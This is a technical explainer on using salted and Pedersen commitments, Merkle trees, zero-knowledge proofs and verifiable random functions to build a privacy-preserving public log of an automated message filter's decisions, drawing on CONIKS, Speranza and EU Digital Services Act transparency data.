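# Privacy-preserving commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for logs of filtered personal messages

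## What a public log of filtered messages has to show and to hide

A public log of filtered messages is a published record that lets outsiders check how an automated filter treated people's private messages without reading them. The filter is an AI model or a set of rules that reads each incoming message and either delivers or withholds it. Email providers have used such filters for spam for decades. The operator is the organisation that runs the filter and writes the log. The policy is the set of rules or the model that the operator has declared in a published version.

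A filter's mistakes are hard to notice. A recipient who never gets a message has no reason to look for it, and a sender who gets no reply can explain the silence in many ways. The operator might run an outdated model, suppress messages that mention a competitor, or let through a kind of message it promised to stop, and neither side would find out. People do object to decisions they are told about. According to European Commission figures in InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026), a Greek trade news article, users have contested 165 million content decisions through online platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

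Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption*, discuss services where only the sender and recipient can read a message. If the provider of such a service keeps its detection list or classifier secret, users cannot readily verify that it detects only what it claims to detect. The same problem arises with a message filter, but the filter's operator reads every message unencrypted, so the log has to hide messages only from the public.

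Four parties matter besides the operator. The sender knows what the message said and when it was sent. The recipient sees whatever the filter passes, and should also be able to find and check the log entries about messages addressed to them. Each entry records one decision or a batch of decisions. An auditor, independent of the operator, checks that the operator built the log correctly and signs its published summaries, without needing access to message text. The public sees the log and the policy, but should not be able to work out from them who received what. It is harder to decide whether to tell the sender about a withheld message, because a notice that helps an honest sender would also help a spammer learn which wording to change.

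### Five goals

| Goal | What goes wrong without it | Main technique |
|---|---|---|
| The operator applied the policy to each entry | The operator withholds a message for an undeclared reason | Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true and reveal nothing else about the data |
| The operator logged every decision | A message disappears and no entry exists for it | Checks by senders and recipients, who find their entries through a verifiable random function (a keyed function whose random-looking output comes with a proof of correct computation) |
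| Everyone sees the same log | The operator shows one version to the auditor and another to a recipient, a split view | Merkle trees, signatures and consistency proofs |
| Message content stays hidden | Readers of the log recover the text | Commitments, short values that fix hidden data now and let the operator reveal it for checking later |
| Metadata stays hidden | Readers learn who gets messages, how many and when | Entry positions that outsiders cannot guess, entries of equal size, and padding (fake entries that mask the number and timing of real ones) |

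Achieving one of these goals does little to achieve the others. An operator could prove every entry correct but leave out the messages it had no right to withhold. It could also log everything faithfully but show the auditor a different log from the one recipients see. Hiding the text still leaves patterns such as entry length visible. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025), a proposal for audit records in areas such as clinical trials, notes that a longer record may indicate medical images or a long clinical note. In a message log, a longer entry could indicate an attachment.

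Scheffler and Mayer distinguish the content a classifier actually picks out from the content it is meant to pick out, such as true spam. A log can show that each decision followed the declared classifier, but not that the classifier is correct. If the classifier wrongly treats appointment reminders as spam, withholding them still complies with the policy.

The two hiding goals also conflict with the others, and companies can exploit the conflict. Hicks (2023), in *SoK: Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies*, recounts that Uber cited privacy concerns to impede drivers who wanted information about the system that governed their work. A cryptographic log is appealing because it would make it harder for an operator to claim that checking its conduct would expose its users.

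### The European Union's database of moderation decisions

The European Union already runs a very large public record of content decisions under the Digital Services Act, and protects privacy by keeping personal data out of it. In the text that the Council of the EU published for the law's adoption in 2022, Article 17 requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when removing or restricting content those users posted. Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send these statements to the European Commission for a public, machine-readable database, and to make sure they contain no personal data. Small firms are exempt unless the Commission has designated their platforms as very large.

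Private messages mostly fall outside the scheme. Recital 14 excludes email and private messaging from the definition of an online platform because the sender chooses a finite set of recipients. Public groups and open channels can still count. The Information Law and Policy Lab (2025), in research for the Dutch consumer and market authority, found the boundary unclear for services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, which mix private conversation with public distribution. Even if Article 17 were extended to messaging, recipients would not be told about withheld messages, because its notice goes to the person who posted the content. It also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which is likely to make up much of what a message filter stops.

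In about September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over the preceding 180 days, with 43% of the decisions fully automated. The volume varies widely, and the Commission figures in InfoCom's article show more than nine billion statements for the first half of 2025. A few online marketplaces account for much of the volume. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, an independent site that re-aggregates the data, reports hundreds of millions of product delistings a month from Google Shopping alone.

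Outsiders can read the type of restriction and the platform's ground for it in each of these statements. They cannot check that ground because the database does not contain the moderated content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Researchers, but not the public, may be able to get the content through a separate access procedure in Article 40 of the Act.

Readers also cannot tell whether the record is complete. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with the summary reports that eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025. They looked at actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions, for which the two counts should have matched. Facebook's figures were fairly close, at 183.87 million in the database and 171.81 million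 in its report. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million actions against 0.15 million in the database, Snapchat 19.79 million against 0.69 million, and YouTube, excluding advertisements, 29.95 million against 0.17 million. X reported 20.87 million and had no corresponding statements in the database. The comparison could find these gaps only because the two accounts differed, so it would miss any decisions that a platform left out of both. The problem was still open on 2 December 2026, when officials and platforms discussed data quality and inconsistencies between the two kinds of reporting at the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

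### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A few standard tools let everyone see the same log and check that it has not changed. One is a hash function, which takes data of any length and returns a short value of fixed length (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256). The same input always gives the same output, a one-letter change gives an unrelated output, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The Commission publishes a hash, made with the older function SHA-1, beside each daily file of its database so that people can confirm that their download arrived intact. This hash reveals accidental damage, but it does not prevent the publisher from changing the file unnoticed, because whoever can replace the file can also replace the hash next to it.

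The operator signs a hash with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the digital signature. Only the holder of the private key can produce that signature, so once other people have copies of the signed hash, the operator cannot credibly deny having published it.

Signing a separate hash for every entry would leave readers with millions of signatures to compare. A Merkle tree reduces the whole log to one hash. Suppose the log holds four entries, e1 to e4, and H is the hash function. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

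```
h1 = H(e1)    h2 = H(e2)    h3 = H(e3)    h4 = H(e4)

h12 = H(h1, h2)             h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)
```

Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs and publishes the new root at the end of each epoch, a fixed interval such as an hour or a day.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry lies under a given root. To prove that e3 is in the log, the operator supplies h4 and h12. The recipient computes h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the signed root. The recipient never needs to see e1, e2 or e4. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof.

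A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Say the log held three entries in the previous epoch, with the root H(h12, h3), and the operator has since added e4. The operator supplies h12, h3 and h4. Anyone who kept the old root can recompute it from h12 and h3, and can recompute the new root from all three values. If the operator had also rewritten e2, h12 would be different and one of the two checks would fail.

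A recipient could receive valid consistency proofs for a version of the log that nobody else sees. To catch this split view, people have to compare the roots they hold, or accept only roots that a trusted auditor has signed. Two different roots for the same epoch, both signed by the operator, are evidence that anyone can verify. Hicks, drawing on earlier work by Chase and Meiklejohn, adds that a well-designed log also prevents anyone from fabricating evidence of misconduct against an honest operator. That matters for a filter because some people will blame it for filtering out messages that no one sent.

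The order of the entries affects which proofs are short. In a tree that grows from left to right, as in the example, a proof that the log has only grown stays short, but a proof of which entries belong to a given person grows in proportion to the log. Hicks describes the alternative of sorting entries by a label, as in a dictionary, which makes lookups efficient but lengthens proofs that nothing has changed. A log of filtered messages needs both kinds of proof, since recipients have to find their own entries and auditors have to follow the log's history.

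Much of the use of these tools is due to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable records of conversations with language models, explains why the approach does not transfer directly to private text. Outside monitors can read logged certificates and notice a suspicious one, but nobody can ask the public to inspect private conversations. Hashing the entries would not be enough to hide them, because anyone can hash a guess at a short message and compare the result with the logged hash.

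### A running example

A hypothetical messaging service illustrates the scale involved. Its 10 million recipients together receive 100 million messages a day, or about 1,157 a second on average. Each message is 500 bytes, which makes 50 gigabytes of text a day. The filter withholds 5% of the messages, or 5 million a day, which is one every two days for the average recipient.

If the operator writes one entry for each decision, the log grows by 18 billion entries in 180 days, nearly five times the European database's recent 180-day count. Logging only the withheld messages would cut this to 900 million. But then a message the filter passed against its policy would have no entry, and anyone who could count a person's entries would know how many of that person's messages the filter had stopped.

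Inclusion proofs are small even for a log of this size. A tree over one day's 100 million entries has 27 levels, so a proof is 27 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 864 bytes. A single tree for a full year would need 36 hashes, or 1,152 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging the actions of AI agents, cites a larger figure from Crosby and Wallach's research on tamper-evident logs, about 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

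### Existing systems

The research literature up to late 2026 describes no deployed log of this exact kind, though a company could be running one without having published research on it. Several designs for recording AI systems' decisions include some of the parts.

*PerceptFence* (2026) filters what an AI assistant sees when a user shares a screen. It records facts about each decision, but not the screen text, in a hash chain, where each record includes a hash of the one before. A checker can therefore detect edited or reordered records. But the check also accepts an empty log or one with its end cut off, so whoever keeps the log could delete the latest decisions unnoticed. *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, replaces sensitive values in its log with hash commitments and seals batches of records under Merkle roots. According to its description, an auditor can verify that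 the log is complete without trusting the operator. A message filter would need further safeguards to make completeness verifiable, because an operator can withhold a message and never write a record.

Other proposals do not provide a public log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents durable receipts for AI policy decisions but includes no public service and no way for users to compare what they have seen. *AIREP* (2026), a format for evidence about single AI decisions, can rely on an outside witness but does not itself provide a log that is the same for everyone.

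*VeriRouter* (2026) comes closest on policy. It concerns services that pass a user's question to one of several language models, and it uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the choice of model followed a specification fixed in advance. An auditor inspects the private data behind that specification and signs an endorsement, which the operator can place in an append-only log. The size class of a proof, or the time it took to produce, can still reveal a little about how much hidden work lay behind it. The larger difference from message filtering is that a user who asks a question knows there was a request and can insist on a proof for it, while the recipient of a withheld message does not know there is anything to ask about.

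## Committing to each decision without revealing the message

Logging a plain hash of a message does not protect it if the message is easy to guess, such as "Your login code is 482913". Anyone who requests their own login code learns the wording, which leaves only a million possible messages to try. Benchmarks that the cryptographer Ron Rothblum gives for an Apple M4 Max processor imply that one core computes about 7 million SHA-256 hashes of this length per second, so the search takes about a seventh of a second. Hashing the time along with the text hardly helps, because an attacker who knows only the hour can try every code with every second in about eight minutes.

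Equal messages also have equal hashes. If a clinic sends the same reminder to 2,000 patients, the log contains 2,000 identical values. Anyone can then see the size of the mailing, and any patient who received the reminder can pick out the other entries for it.

*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) deals with a similar problem in a directory of public keys for encrypted messaging. If the directory placed users by a plain hash of their usernames, an attacker could hash likely names offline and learn who was registered. CONIKS therefore hides each user's position and stores a commitment to the user's key data instead of the data. Commitments can protect messages in the same way.

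### Salted commitments

To prevent guessing, the operator hashes the message m together with a random value r, called a salt, and publishes the result:

```
C = H(r, m)
```

The operator draws a new salt r for every commitment C and keeps the salt private. To open the commitment later, the operator reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with C.

*Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), a draft internet standard for key directories, uses a version of this construction with a 16-byte random value and a 32-byte result. It computes the result with HMAC, a standard way of combining a hash function with a key. The key is a public constant, so all the secrecy comes from the random value.

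A commitment scheme has to be hiding and binding. In the test for hiding, an attacker chooses two messages, and the operator secretly picks one at random and publishes a commitment to it. The scheme is hiding if no attacker with realistic computing power can tell which message the operator picked noticeably more than half the time. *Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) defines hiding against an attacker who can see many commitments to the same message, so its definition also covers the clinic's mailing.

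A scheme is binding if nobody with realistic computing power can find one commitment with two valid openings, that is, values for which

```
H(r, m) = H(r', m')    and    m ≠ m'
```

The attacker in this definition is the operator, who chooses both the message and the salt.

To hide messages reliably, each commitment needs its own long, secret salt. If the operator reuses a salt, equal messages again give equal values, and opening one commitment reveals the salt needed to guess the messages in the others. A 32-bit salt on a field that can only be "pass" or "withhold" leaves about 8.6 billion combinations, which one core can try in 20 minutes. With a 128-bit salt, the same search would take more than 10^24 years. A thief who steals the salts can guess messages as if the log held plain hashes.

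Hash collisions break binding because an operator that found two message-salt pairs with the same hash could log one message and later reveal the other. By trying many inputs and comparing the results, the operator can expect to find a collision after about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit hash. Melara and colleagues therefore require twice as many output bits as the desired security level, so SHA-256 gives 128-bit security. Cutting its output to 8 bytes would save three quarters of the log's space, but the operator could then find a collision in about ten minutes on one core.

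Collisions matter more in this log than in some other uses of salted hashes, because the party that creates the commitments is the one whose conduct is in question. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a standard for digital credentials, recommend a collision-resistant hash function but do not consider it essential for the expected uses. Only the issuer could exploit a collision, and people who accept the credential already trust the issuer.

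### Pedersen commitments

A Pedersen commitment uses arithmetic in a group, a set of elements with a multiplication rule, where the number of elements is a large prime q. Two elements of the group, g and h, are public, but nobody may know the exponent x for which h = g^x. Finding x is the discrete logarithm problem, which no ordinary computer can feasibly solve in a well-chosen group. To commit to a number m, the operator picks r at random from 0 to q − 1 and publishes

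```
C = g^m · h^r
```

The hiding is unconditional. For every other number m', exactly one r' gives the same C, so C gives even an attacker with unlimited computing power no reason to prefer one value over another. Such an attacker could break a salted hash by trying every salt.

The binding rests on discrete logarithms. Anyone who can open C in two ways can compute x = (m − m') / (r' − r) modulo q. Conversely, an operator that knows x can open any commitment to any value. Multiplication modulo 23 shows this in miniature. There g = 2 and h = 3 both generate a group of 11 elements, and x is 8, since 2^8 leaves a remainder of 3. Let 1 stand for "withhold" and 0 for "pass":

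```
"withhold", r = 2:    2^1 · 3^2 = 18    (mod 23)
"pass",     r = 9:    2^0 · 3^9 = 18    (mod 23)
```

The operator must not choose h freely, because it could pick x first and calculate h from it. Merrill and colleagues assume a one-time trusted setup, perhaps run by a standards body. Another common method is to derive h from a hash of a public phrase. A large quantum computer could calculate x however h was chosen. An operator could then use x to change what old entries appear to contain, but even that computer could not reveal their original contents.

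Pedersen commitments can also be added. Multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum of their contents:

```
C1 · C2 = g^(m1 + m2) · h^(r1 + r2)
```

In the running example of 100 million messages a day, anyone could multiply all the day's decision commitments. The operator would then open only the product to show that the filter withheld 5 million messages, without revealing which ones. An operator could falsely lower the total by committing to a number such as −1 in some entries, so it would also have to prove that each entry contains 0 or 1.

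Merrill and colleagues measured 82 microseconds for one Pedersen commitment on a desktop computer. At that speed, committing to a day's decisions would take about 2.3 hours on one core. A 500-byte message is too large to be the number m in the group they used, so the operator would have to hash it first, and binding would then also depend on the hash function. Salted hashes are simpler for message text, and Pedersen commitments suit short fields such as the decision.

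### An entry for one withheld message

Suppose Alice's dentist sends her a message that her appointment has moved to Tuesday at 9:40, with a shortened link to confirm. The filter withholds it under rule 17 of policy version 42, which covers shortened links from senders who are not in the recipient's contacts. The operator records five fields:

| Field | Value in Alice's entry | A reason to open this field alone |
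|---|---|---|
| Policy version | 42 | An auditor asks which version the operator says it applied |
| Decision | withhold | Alice wants to prove that the operator stopped a message |
| Rule cited | 17 | A regulator counts how often the operator relies on one rule |
| Time | 4 December 2026, 09:12:31 | Alice wants to show that a warning would have reached her in time |
| Message | the dentist's text | The dentist wants to check that the operator logged the right text |

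The operator commits to each field separately and hashes the five results into one value for the whole entry:

```
C1 = H(r1, "policy version", "42")
C2 = H(r2, "decision", "withhold")
C3 = H(r3, "rule", "17")
C4 = H(r4, "time", "2026-12-04 09:12:31")
C5 = H(r5, "message", the dentist's text)

C  = H(C1, C2, C3, C4, C5)
```

This follows the method of Fett and colleagues, whose standard lets a credential holder show an address without revealing a date of birth. They also hash each field's name with its value and require a separate salt for each field. If Alice's entry had only one salt, opening the decision would reveal that salt, and anyone could then test guesses at the time or the message.

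The number of fields can also reveal information. The credential standard allows decoy hashes to hide the number. A filter's log can instead include all five fields in every entry and record "none" as the rule for a message that passed.

Once Alice has found her entry, the operator gives her all five openings and she checks them against C. She then complains to an ombudsman, and to keep the message private she hands over the openings of the first four fields and C5 without its opening. The ombudsman recomputes C1 to C4, combines them with C5, and gets C. This confirms what the operator recorded about its decision, but C5 does not help the ombudsman guess the text.

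Even though the dentist knows the full text of the message, they cannot tell from the log whether C refers to it. If Alice or the operator gives them r5 and the values C1 to C4, the dentist can confirm the logged text without learning whether the filter passed the message.

Alice cannot take an opening back. The ombudsman could forward it to anyone, and the recipient could check it just as easily. If Alice reveals the time to one person and the message to another, they can link the two because both see the same C. Fett and colleagues describe this kind of linking for credentials and suggest issuing several copies of each credential with new salts. That does not work well for a log that should contain exactly one entry per decision.

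### A day's entries under one root

Each entry's commitment is 32 bytes, so the commitments for a day's 100 million entries take 3.2 gigabytes, compared with 50 gigabytes for the messages. Publishing the five field commitments separately would take 16 gigabytes. The entry commitments are the leaves of the day's Merkle tree, so Alice's inclusion proof is still 27 hashes (864 bytes).

To prove only that the operator recorded "withhold", Alice supplies that word, its 16-byte salt, the other four field commitments (128 bytes) and the inclusion proof. These total just over 1,000 bytes.

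The operator also has to store the salts, which take up 8 gigabytes a day at five salts per entry. McMillion and Linker allow a log to derive them from a secret key, as long as they look random to everyone else and the log can still permanently delete individual salts, for example to comply with privacy laws.

A commitment binds the operator only once someone else has a copy of it or of the root above it. If the operator shares a root only once a day, it could receive a complaint in the afternoon and change the rule it had cited that morning. Sharing a root every hour leaves less time for such changes. Each hour's tree would hold about 4.2 million entries, with inclusion proofs of 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

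### Choosing the hash function

If the operator later has to prove in zero knowledge that rule 17 matched the dentist's message, the proof must also show that this is the message in the commitment. The circuit, which represents the computation as a list of algebraic equations called constraints, must therefore include the hash function. More constraints generally mean more work for the prover.

SHA-256 works on individual bits, while many proof systems use arithmetic modulo a large prime. To prove a SHA-256 hash, these systems have to split every 32-bit word into bits and constrain each bit separately. According to *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* (Ivezic, 2026), one run of SHA-256's core function, which handles 64 bytes, can need tens of thousands of constraints. Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits, uses the proof system's own arithmetic and often needs only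 hundreds. A 500-byte message with its salt fills nine SHA-256 blocks. At 25,000 constraints per block, proving that the message matches its commitment takes 225,000 constraints alone, compared with a few thousand for Poseidon.

For several years this difference was a strong reason to choose Poseidon, but new proof systems that compute directly on bits have largely removed it. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) reports proving 42,000 SHA-256 blocks per second on one laptop core. *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) reports proving 401,000 hashes per second on 12 cores, and the hash of a single 2-kibibyte message in 6.2 milliseconds. If each of the 401,000 hashes covers one block, a laptop could prove the message hashing for all 100 million daily entries in about 37 minutes.

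That figure does not include the filter's rules. Rothblum describes Flock as a research prototype that proves large batches of one fixed circuit, not arbitrary programs. A short proof is not necessarily zero-knowledge, so a message log would need a variant that also hides the witness.

The security evidence favours the older functions. Ivezic reports that nobody has published a practical break of Poseidon with its recommended settings, but that researchers have found a partial collision in the full function and still cannot confidently estimate how much computation a complete attack would take. *Skipping Class* (Merz and Rodríguez García, 2026) presents new algebraic attacks on Poseidon2, its faster successor. Khovratovich (2026), one of Poseidon's designers, says that public scrutiny of such functions takes years. SHA-256 has had 25 years of scrutiny, and the best collision attack reaches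 38 of its 64 rounds, according to HeadTopics' *Ethereum Foundation Selects Keccak-256 Hash Function For Network Security*.

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, had funded work on circuit-friendly hashes since 2018 but changed course in 2026. Exame's *Ethereum faz grande mudança em cripto* (2026) quotes Foundation researcher Justin Drake as saying that conventional hashes can now match Poseidon inside a proof. In November the Foundation recommended Keccak-256, a conventional hash with an even larger margin against known collision attacks.

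For a new message log, SHA-256 or Keccak-256 now looks like the better choice, because the commitments have to stay binding for years, while the operator can replace the proof system whenever a faster one appears. Rothblum makes a related point that Poseidon is efficient only in proof systems that use the arithmetic it was designed for. Publishing both a SHA-256 and a Poseidon commitment to each message would still require SHA-256 in the circuit, because the operator would have to prove that the two contain the same text.

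### Proving that two entries concern the same person

None of the five fields identifies Alice as the recipient, so an operator could log one copy of a mass mailing and show the same entry to every recipient. A sixth field containing a commitment to the recipient's identity can prevent this. If it is a Pedersen commitment, Alice can also prove facts about the field without opening it.

Merrill and colleagues developed a suitable proof for Speranza, a system for signing open-source software. A software repository publishes a commitment to the identity of each package's maintainer. When the maintainer releases a new version, a certificate authority checks their login and issues a certificate with a fresh commitment to the same identity. The maintainer then proves that the two commitments match. Merrill and colleagues call such matching pairs identity co-commitments. People who download the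 package learn that an authorised person signed it, but not who.

Let the two commitments be c1 = g^m · h^r1 and c2 = g^m · h^r2, where m now encodes the identity. The proof, a construction known as Chaum–Pedersen, has four steps:

```
1. The prover picks random k, s1, s2 and computes
       a1 = g^k · h^s1        a2 = g^k · h^s2

2. The prover computes the challenge d = H(c1, c2, a1, a2)

3. The prover sends a1 and a2 with the responses (mod q)
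       z = k + d·m    t1 = s1 + d·r1    t2 = s2 + d·r2

4. The verifier recomputes d and checks that
       g^z · h^t1 = a1 · c1^d
       g^z · h^t2 = a2 · c2^d
```

Both checks use the same z. If the commitments contained different identities, a single z would satisfy both only for one particular value of d, and the prover cannot control d because it comes from a hash. The random numbers k, s1 and s2 mask the identity and the salts in the responses. In Merrill and colleagues' tests, creating the proof took 188 microseconds and checking it took 272.

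In a message log, Alice could use this to show the ombudsman that twelve withheld messages were all addressed to one person, without naming that person. With a similar field for the sender, a small business could show that the filter had withheld forty of its messages, provided the operator or the recipients supplied the salts.

The privacy risk is different in Speranza, where package names are public and it does little harm if people can see that one unnamed maintainer signed every release of a package. Here, if the operator published a proof linking each of Alice's entries to one registered commitment, anyone could count her messages. Linking only neighbouring entries would be no safer, because anyone could follow the links from one entry to the next. Alice should send these proofs privately, and only for the entries she is complaining about.

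### What the operator can still get wrong

Once other people hold the signed root, the operator cannot change Alice's entry and still produce openings that match the root. But the entry could have been false when the operator wrote it. The operator might have run version 41 of the policy and recorded version 42, or withheld the message because the dentist advertises with a competitor and then cited rule 17. Alice never received the message, so she would have to ask the dentist whether the logged text is what the dentist sent.

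Speranza has a similar weakness. Merrill and colleagues point out that a public log of its certificates would not reveal a dishonest certificate authority, because the names in the certificates are hidden. The filter's commitments do not by themselves show that its decision was right. An ombudsman with all of Alice's openings could check whether rule 17 matches her message, but only by reading it.

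## Letting each person find their own entries: verifiable random functions

If a single tree holds a day's 100 million entries, Alice cannot find the about ten that concern her. The operator could send her a list, but she could not tell whether it was complete or whether an ombudsman would receive the same one. Her name must therefore determine her place in the log, so that the operator cannot choose it, but outsiders must not be able to calculate that place.

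Melara and colleagues had to meet the same two requirements in CONIKS, their directory of public keys. A sender's app uses such a directory to look up a recipient's current key, whereas Alice uses a filter's log to look up what happened to her messages on a particular day. Finding the right record works in much the same way in both, but checking it works differently.

### Why a plain hash of the name gives people away

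CONIKS keeps its records in a prefix tree, where a string of bits, the index, fixes the position of each record. Starting from the root, a 0 means going left and a 1 means going right, until only one record remains in the branch. With three people and three-bit indexes, the tree might look like this:

```
root
 ├─ 0
 │   ├─ 00 ── empty
 │   └─ 01
 │       ├─ 010 ── Alice
 │       └─ 011 ── Bob
 └─ 1 ── Carol (110)
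```

An inclusion proof for Alice consists of the hashes beside her path, which belong to Bob's leaf, the empty node 00 and Carol's leaf. The server can also prove that an index is absent. To prove that nobody has the index 001, it shows that the path ends at the empty node. To prove that nobody has the index 100, it shows that the path ends at Carol's leaf and that the index there is 110.

If the index were a plain hash of the username, this last proof would give Carol's hash to anyone who asked, and they could use it to guess her username. If usernames are mobile numbers with a billion possibilities, trying them all takes less than two and a half minutes on one core.

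Alice's own inclusion proof also reveals which neighbouring branches are occupied. In a directory of 10 million people, the nearest neighbour's branch is typically about 24 bits deep. Only about 60 of the billion numbers have hashes that fall into such a branch, so anyone who sees the proof knows that at least one of them is registered. They also know that nobody whose hash falls into an empty branch is registered. Melara and colleagues note that a security extension to the internet's domain name system had a similar weakness, because it sorted records by the hash of the domain name.

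### What a verifiable random function guarantees

The operator could stop outsiders from guessing by computing each index with a keyed hash, which only the holder of the secret key can calculate. But Alice could not check her index, so the operator could give her one index and the ombudsman another.

A verifiable random function (VRF) adds a proof. In the specification RFC 9381, Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, describe it as the public-key version of a keyed hash. The operator keeps a secret key SK, publishes a public key PK, and applies three algorithms to a label such as Alice's name:

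```
output = VRF_hash(SK, label)
proof  = VRF_prove(SK, label)

VRF_verify(PK, label, proof)  gives the output, or "invalid"
```

Pseudorandomness means that nobody without the secret key or the proof can distinguish a label's output from a random value, even after seeing the outputs and proofs for many other labels. Uniqueness means that nobody, including the operator, can find valid proofs of two different outputs for the same label and public key. Collision resistance means that nobody can find two labels with the same output.

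An ordinary commitment to Alice's name would not provide uniqueness. The operator could create as many valid positions for her as it liked by choosing a new salt for each commitment.

The operator generates the keys in this log, so uniqueness must hold even if it generates them dishonestly. Goldberg and colleagues call this full uniqueness. Their RSA-based VRF lacks this property, and they forbid its use where a dishonest party might create the keys. Their elliptic-curve version has it as long as the person checking takes the curve from the specification, not the operator. If that person also rejects a few weak public keys, this version is fully collision-resistant.

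### The elliptic-curve VRF step by step

An elliptic curve provides a group in which discrete logarithms are hard to find, the same property that Pedersen commitments require. RFC 9381 writes the group operation as addition, but the steps below use powers, as in the earlier examples. The public element g generates a group with q elements.

```
Keys:  secret x,  public Y = g^x

To prove:
  1. Hash the label to a group element P
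  2. Compute V = P^x
  3. Derive a secret number k from the secret key and P,
     and compute d = H(Y, P, V, g^k, P^k)
  4. Compute z = k + d·x   (mod q)

  The proof is (V, d, z). The output is H(V).

To verify:
  1. Hash the label to P again
  2. Compute U = g^z / Y^d   and   W = P^z / V^d
  3. Accept if H(Y, P, V, U, W) = d
```

The hash in the first step must produce an element P for which nobody knows an exponent e with P = g^e. Anyone who knew e could compute V as Y^e from the public key alone and predict Alice's index.

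Steps 3 and 4 are a Chaum–Pedersen proof, like the one that showed two commitments contained the same identity. Here it shows that the same exponent turns g into Y and P into V, without revealing that exponent. In an honestly generated proof, U equals g^k and W equals P^k, so the hash is d again.

Multiplication modulo 23 with g = 2 and q = 11 again gives a miniature example. Let x be 5, so that Y = 9. Suppose Alice's label hashes to P = 3, k is 4, and the challenge d comes out as 7:

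```
V = 3^5 = 13      g^k = 2^4 = 16      P^k = 3^4 = 12
z = 4 + 7·5 = 39 = 6   (mod 11)

U = 2^6 / 9^7  = 18 / 4 = 16
W = 3^6 / 13^7 = 16 / 9 = 12
```

U and W match the values the operator started from, so the proof is valid. If the operator had used any value other than V = 13, the check would succeed only if the hash happened to produce one particular d. With the 16-byte challenge in RFC 9381, the chance of that is about 1 in 2^128 per attempt.

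On the common curve edwards25519, V takes 32 bytes, d takes 16 and z takes 32, so the proof is 80 bytes. The output is 64 bytes, and a log can use the first 32 as the private index.

The operator has to keep k secret, because anyone who learns k for a single proof can calculate the secret key as x = (z − k) / d. The proof is also sensitive, because anyone who holds it can test names against it until one verifies. The public tree should therefore contain only outputs, and the operator should send Alice's proof only to Alice.

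### Why an ordinary signature would allow two entries

A digital signature looks like a simpler solution. Only the operator can sign Alice's name, anyone can check the signature, and its hash could serve as her index. But common schemes such as Schnorr signatures include a random number that the signer chooses:

```
R = g^k      d = H(R, label)      z = k + d·x   (mod q)
```

Every choice of k gives a different valid signature (R, z) on the same label, and so a different index. A dishonest operator could sign Alice's name twice and file two records at different indexes, one that includes the dentist's withheld message and one that omits it. It could then show the first to Alice and the second to the ombudsman. Both signatures would be valid, and because both records are in the same tree, comparing tree roots would not expose the trick.

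With the VRF, V depends only on the label and the key. If the operator chooses a different k, d and z change, but V and the index stay the same.

Some signature schemes derive k from the message and the secret key by a fixed rule. This does not solve the problem because, as Melara and colleagues point out, nobody without the secret key can check that the signer followed the rule. Schemes such as RSA and BLS, whose signatures include no random number, are suitable if the keys are well formed.

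### How CONIKS works

CONIKS needs only a verifiable unpredictable function (VUF), a simpler relative of the VRF whose output outsiders cannot predict but might distinguish from random. For a username u, the index is

```
i = H(VUF(u))
```

The leaf at this index contains a commitment to the username and its public keys. A dishonest server could generate its VRF key so that two usernames share an index. Because the commitment includes the username, the server can open the leaf for only one of them.

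At the end of each epoch, the server signs the root of the tree together with the epoch number, the hash of the previous signed root and a summary of its settings, including the public key of the VUF. The signed roots therefore form a chain, and a server that shows two people different roots for one epoch must maintain two separate chains from then on, because neither person's app will accept a root from the other chain. The operator of a filter could add a hash of its current policy to the settings, so that every signed root also commits the operator to a specific version of the policy.

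Each user's app checks its own record in every epoch. Otherwise the server could insert a false key for an hour, let a sender encrypt a message with it, and then restore the right one. For a directory of about 4 billion users, with hourly epochs and 1% of users changing keys each day, Melara and colleagues calculated that each app would download 17.6 kilobytes per day for these checks. This consists of a 64-byte signature and about 21 changed hashes each hour.

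Their prototype, running on a 2.4 GHz server, took 2.6 seconds on average to add 1,000 records to a tree of 10 million users and compute the new root. A filter's log needs far more additions than a key directory, since most recipients get messages every day but few change their keys. At the prototype's speed, 10 million additions would take about seven hours on one machine. Melara and colleagues say that the code is relatively unoptimised and that the work can be divided almost perfectly between machines.

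### Later designs: versions, freshness and stolen keys

CONIKS keeps each user at one position, so people who hold certain proofs can notice when a neighbour's record changes. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Key Directories*, by Chase, Deshpande and Ghosh, presents SEEMless, a design that gives each version of a key its own label, such as (Alice, 1) or (Alice, 2). The VRF maps these labels to unrelated positions. The server only adds records, so Alice can look through her history in one tree without having checked every epoch.

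An old version stays in the tree, so the server could present it as the current one. SEEMless therefore keeps a second tree for outdated versions. When a sender's app asks for Alice's key, the server proves that the version it returns is in the first tree and absent from the second.

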